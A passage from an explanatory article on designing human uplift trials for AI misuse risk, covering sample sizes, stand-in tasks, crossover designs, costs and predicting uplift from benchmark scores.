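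A hard task can make an effect easier to detect because few people succeed without AI. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 21%, about 57 people per arm give 95% power. But if the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails in both groups, the trial provides almost no information about the size of the effect.

A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that nobody would care about the uplift if the practice environment did not resemble the real world. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on the others, which a study has to leave out to stay manageable.

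Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether safe tasks can stand in for harmful ones. Researchers would describe each task by 18 features, such as the expertise, tools and time it requires, and use them to calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. If it does, uplift on a safe task might also indicate uplift on a similar harmful one.

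The last step is difficult because nobody can ethically measure uplift on the harmful task itself. Researchers can only check the method on safe tasks and hope it also works for harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also give two different standards of proof. In one place they require that a stand-in explain more than 25% of the variation in results on another task, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In their appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

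Their worked example also calls for caution. Using numbers they chose for illustration, it gives a stand-in with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid. With the same numbers, a task with no similarity at all would still have a 68% chance. They acknowledge that the method needs real data. Until someone collects it, evaluators will have to rely mostly on expert judgement about whether a task is realistic.

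### Measuring progress in steps

Scoring each step of a task gives information about people who never finish it. In the Active Site trial, step scores showed more signs of a benefit than the count of completed projects did. Testing for a benefit also takes fewer participants when a step has a moderate success rate. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 94 people per arm at 80% power, compared with 430 for a rise from 5% to 10%.

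But someone who gets further is still not dangerous if they can't complete the last step. Hong and colleagues also found that some of the milestones they had chosen in advance came too late to distinguish people who had made good early progress from those who had made almost none. They later divided the tasks into smaller steps, but choosing steps after seeing the results gives researchers more freedom to find a favourable pattern. Organisers should therefore define the small steps before the trial starts.

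The organisers must also decide whether people who fail a step can continue. If they give everyone a correct starting point for each new step, they can measure every step for every participant, but they can't see how an early mistake affects later work or whether the same few people succeed at everything. A large trial could let most participants work from start to finish and use a smaller, separate group to study individual steps.

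### Experts as their own controls

Small trials with experts face a different problem, because random assignment could easily put more of the experienced people in one group. A researcher who finished a doctorate last year and one with 20 years of experience may both count as experts.

In a crossover trial, each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it. Half of them, chosen at random, start with AI. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in experience matter much less. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, the number of participants needed is:

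crossover total / two-group total = (1 − r) / 2

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and AI adds 10 points, a trial with separate groups would need about 126 experts for 80% power. A crossover trial, in which each expert works both with and without AI, would need about 19 if the correlation between each expert's two scores is 0.7.

Researchers have used crossover trials to test for misuse before, but not with this kind of expert. Vaccaro and colleagues list a cybersecurity test by Meta in which 62 of the company's employees took part in both stages. Ten of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study alternated between working with and without AI.

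The main weakness is that an expert who learns a good method from the AI can use it again in a later session without AI. In the example, if experts who start with AI keep 6 of the 10 points they gained, the measured gain falls from 10 points to 7. A break between sessions would not remove that knowledge. Unrelated tasks would reduce the problem but also lower the correlation that makes the design efficient.

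A crossover also does not make success at new research easier to define. If nobody can safely build an expert's design, graders have to rely on the written plan.

### Cost, timing and predictions from benchmarks

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people in each of two arms would cost about $10.7 million. The real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed, according to Righetti's post for METR. He puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but he notes that models often outscore the experts within months, after which the benchmark can no longer show that a model is safe.

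Under one proposal, developers would run cheaper tests on each new model between six-monthly trials. AI companies could share the cost of the trials, or government institutes could run them. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, organisers could keep recruiting participants as new models appeared. Successive groups would then use different models, so each new model would need its own control group from the same period.

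Such a schedule helps little with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after a bad result. Even for closed models, a trial that takes a year to organise will test an old model unless the laboratory, tasks and staff are ready beforehand.

Simulated users would be faster, but in the medical study they did much better than real people, so it is safer to use them to find faults in a task before a trial than to replace participants. Collecting predictions in advance, as Parry and colleagues did for the Active Site trial, takes little effort and shows whether a result should change anyone's mind.

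Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another way to cover the gaps between trials, which is to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted U = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Past trials would supply the weights, β. A developer could then put a new model's scores into the formula and run human trials only as an occasional check or when the predicted U crossed a preset limit. Biology and cybersecurity would have separate formulas because different skills matter in each.

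There is too little data for this so far. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated nine public evaluations, which provide only nine values of U, several of them for the same models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a U of 2.1 in one trial, 1.5 in another on a similar task and 1.32 in a third on a different task. Its benchmark scores were the same each time, so the variation must come from the tasks, the participants or chance.

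A formula fitted to old trials also assumes that people will keep using AI in the same way. If they start handing whole tasks to agents, the relation between benchmark scores and uplift will change, but the formula's predictions won't reflect it. Regular trials that include both practised users and agents carrying out whole tasks could detect the change and supply the data for a new formula.

Those trials will be useful to outsiders only if organisers publish enough detail. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Some details could help an attacker, so practitioners suggest giving full methods to a restricted group of reviewers and a less detailed account to the public. The public account could at least include the success rate, number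 of attempts and time limit for every arm, which can be reported without publishing a dangerous method.
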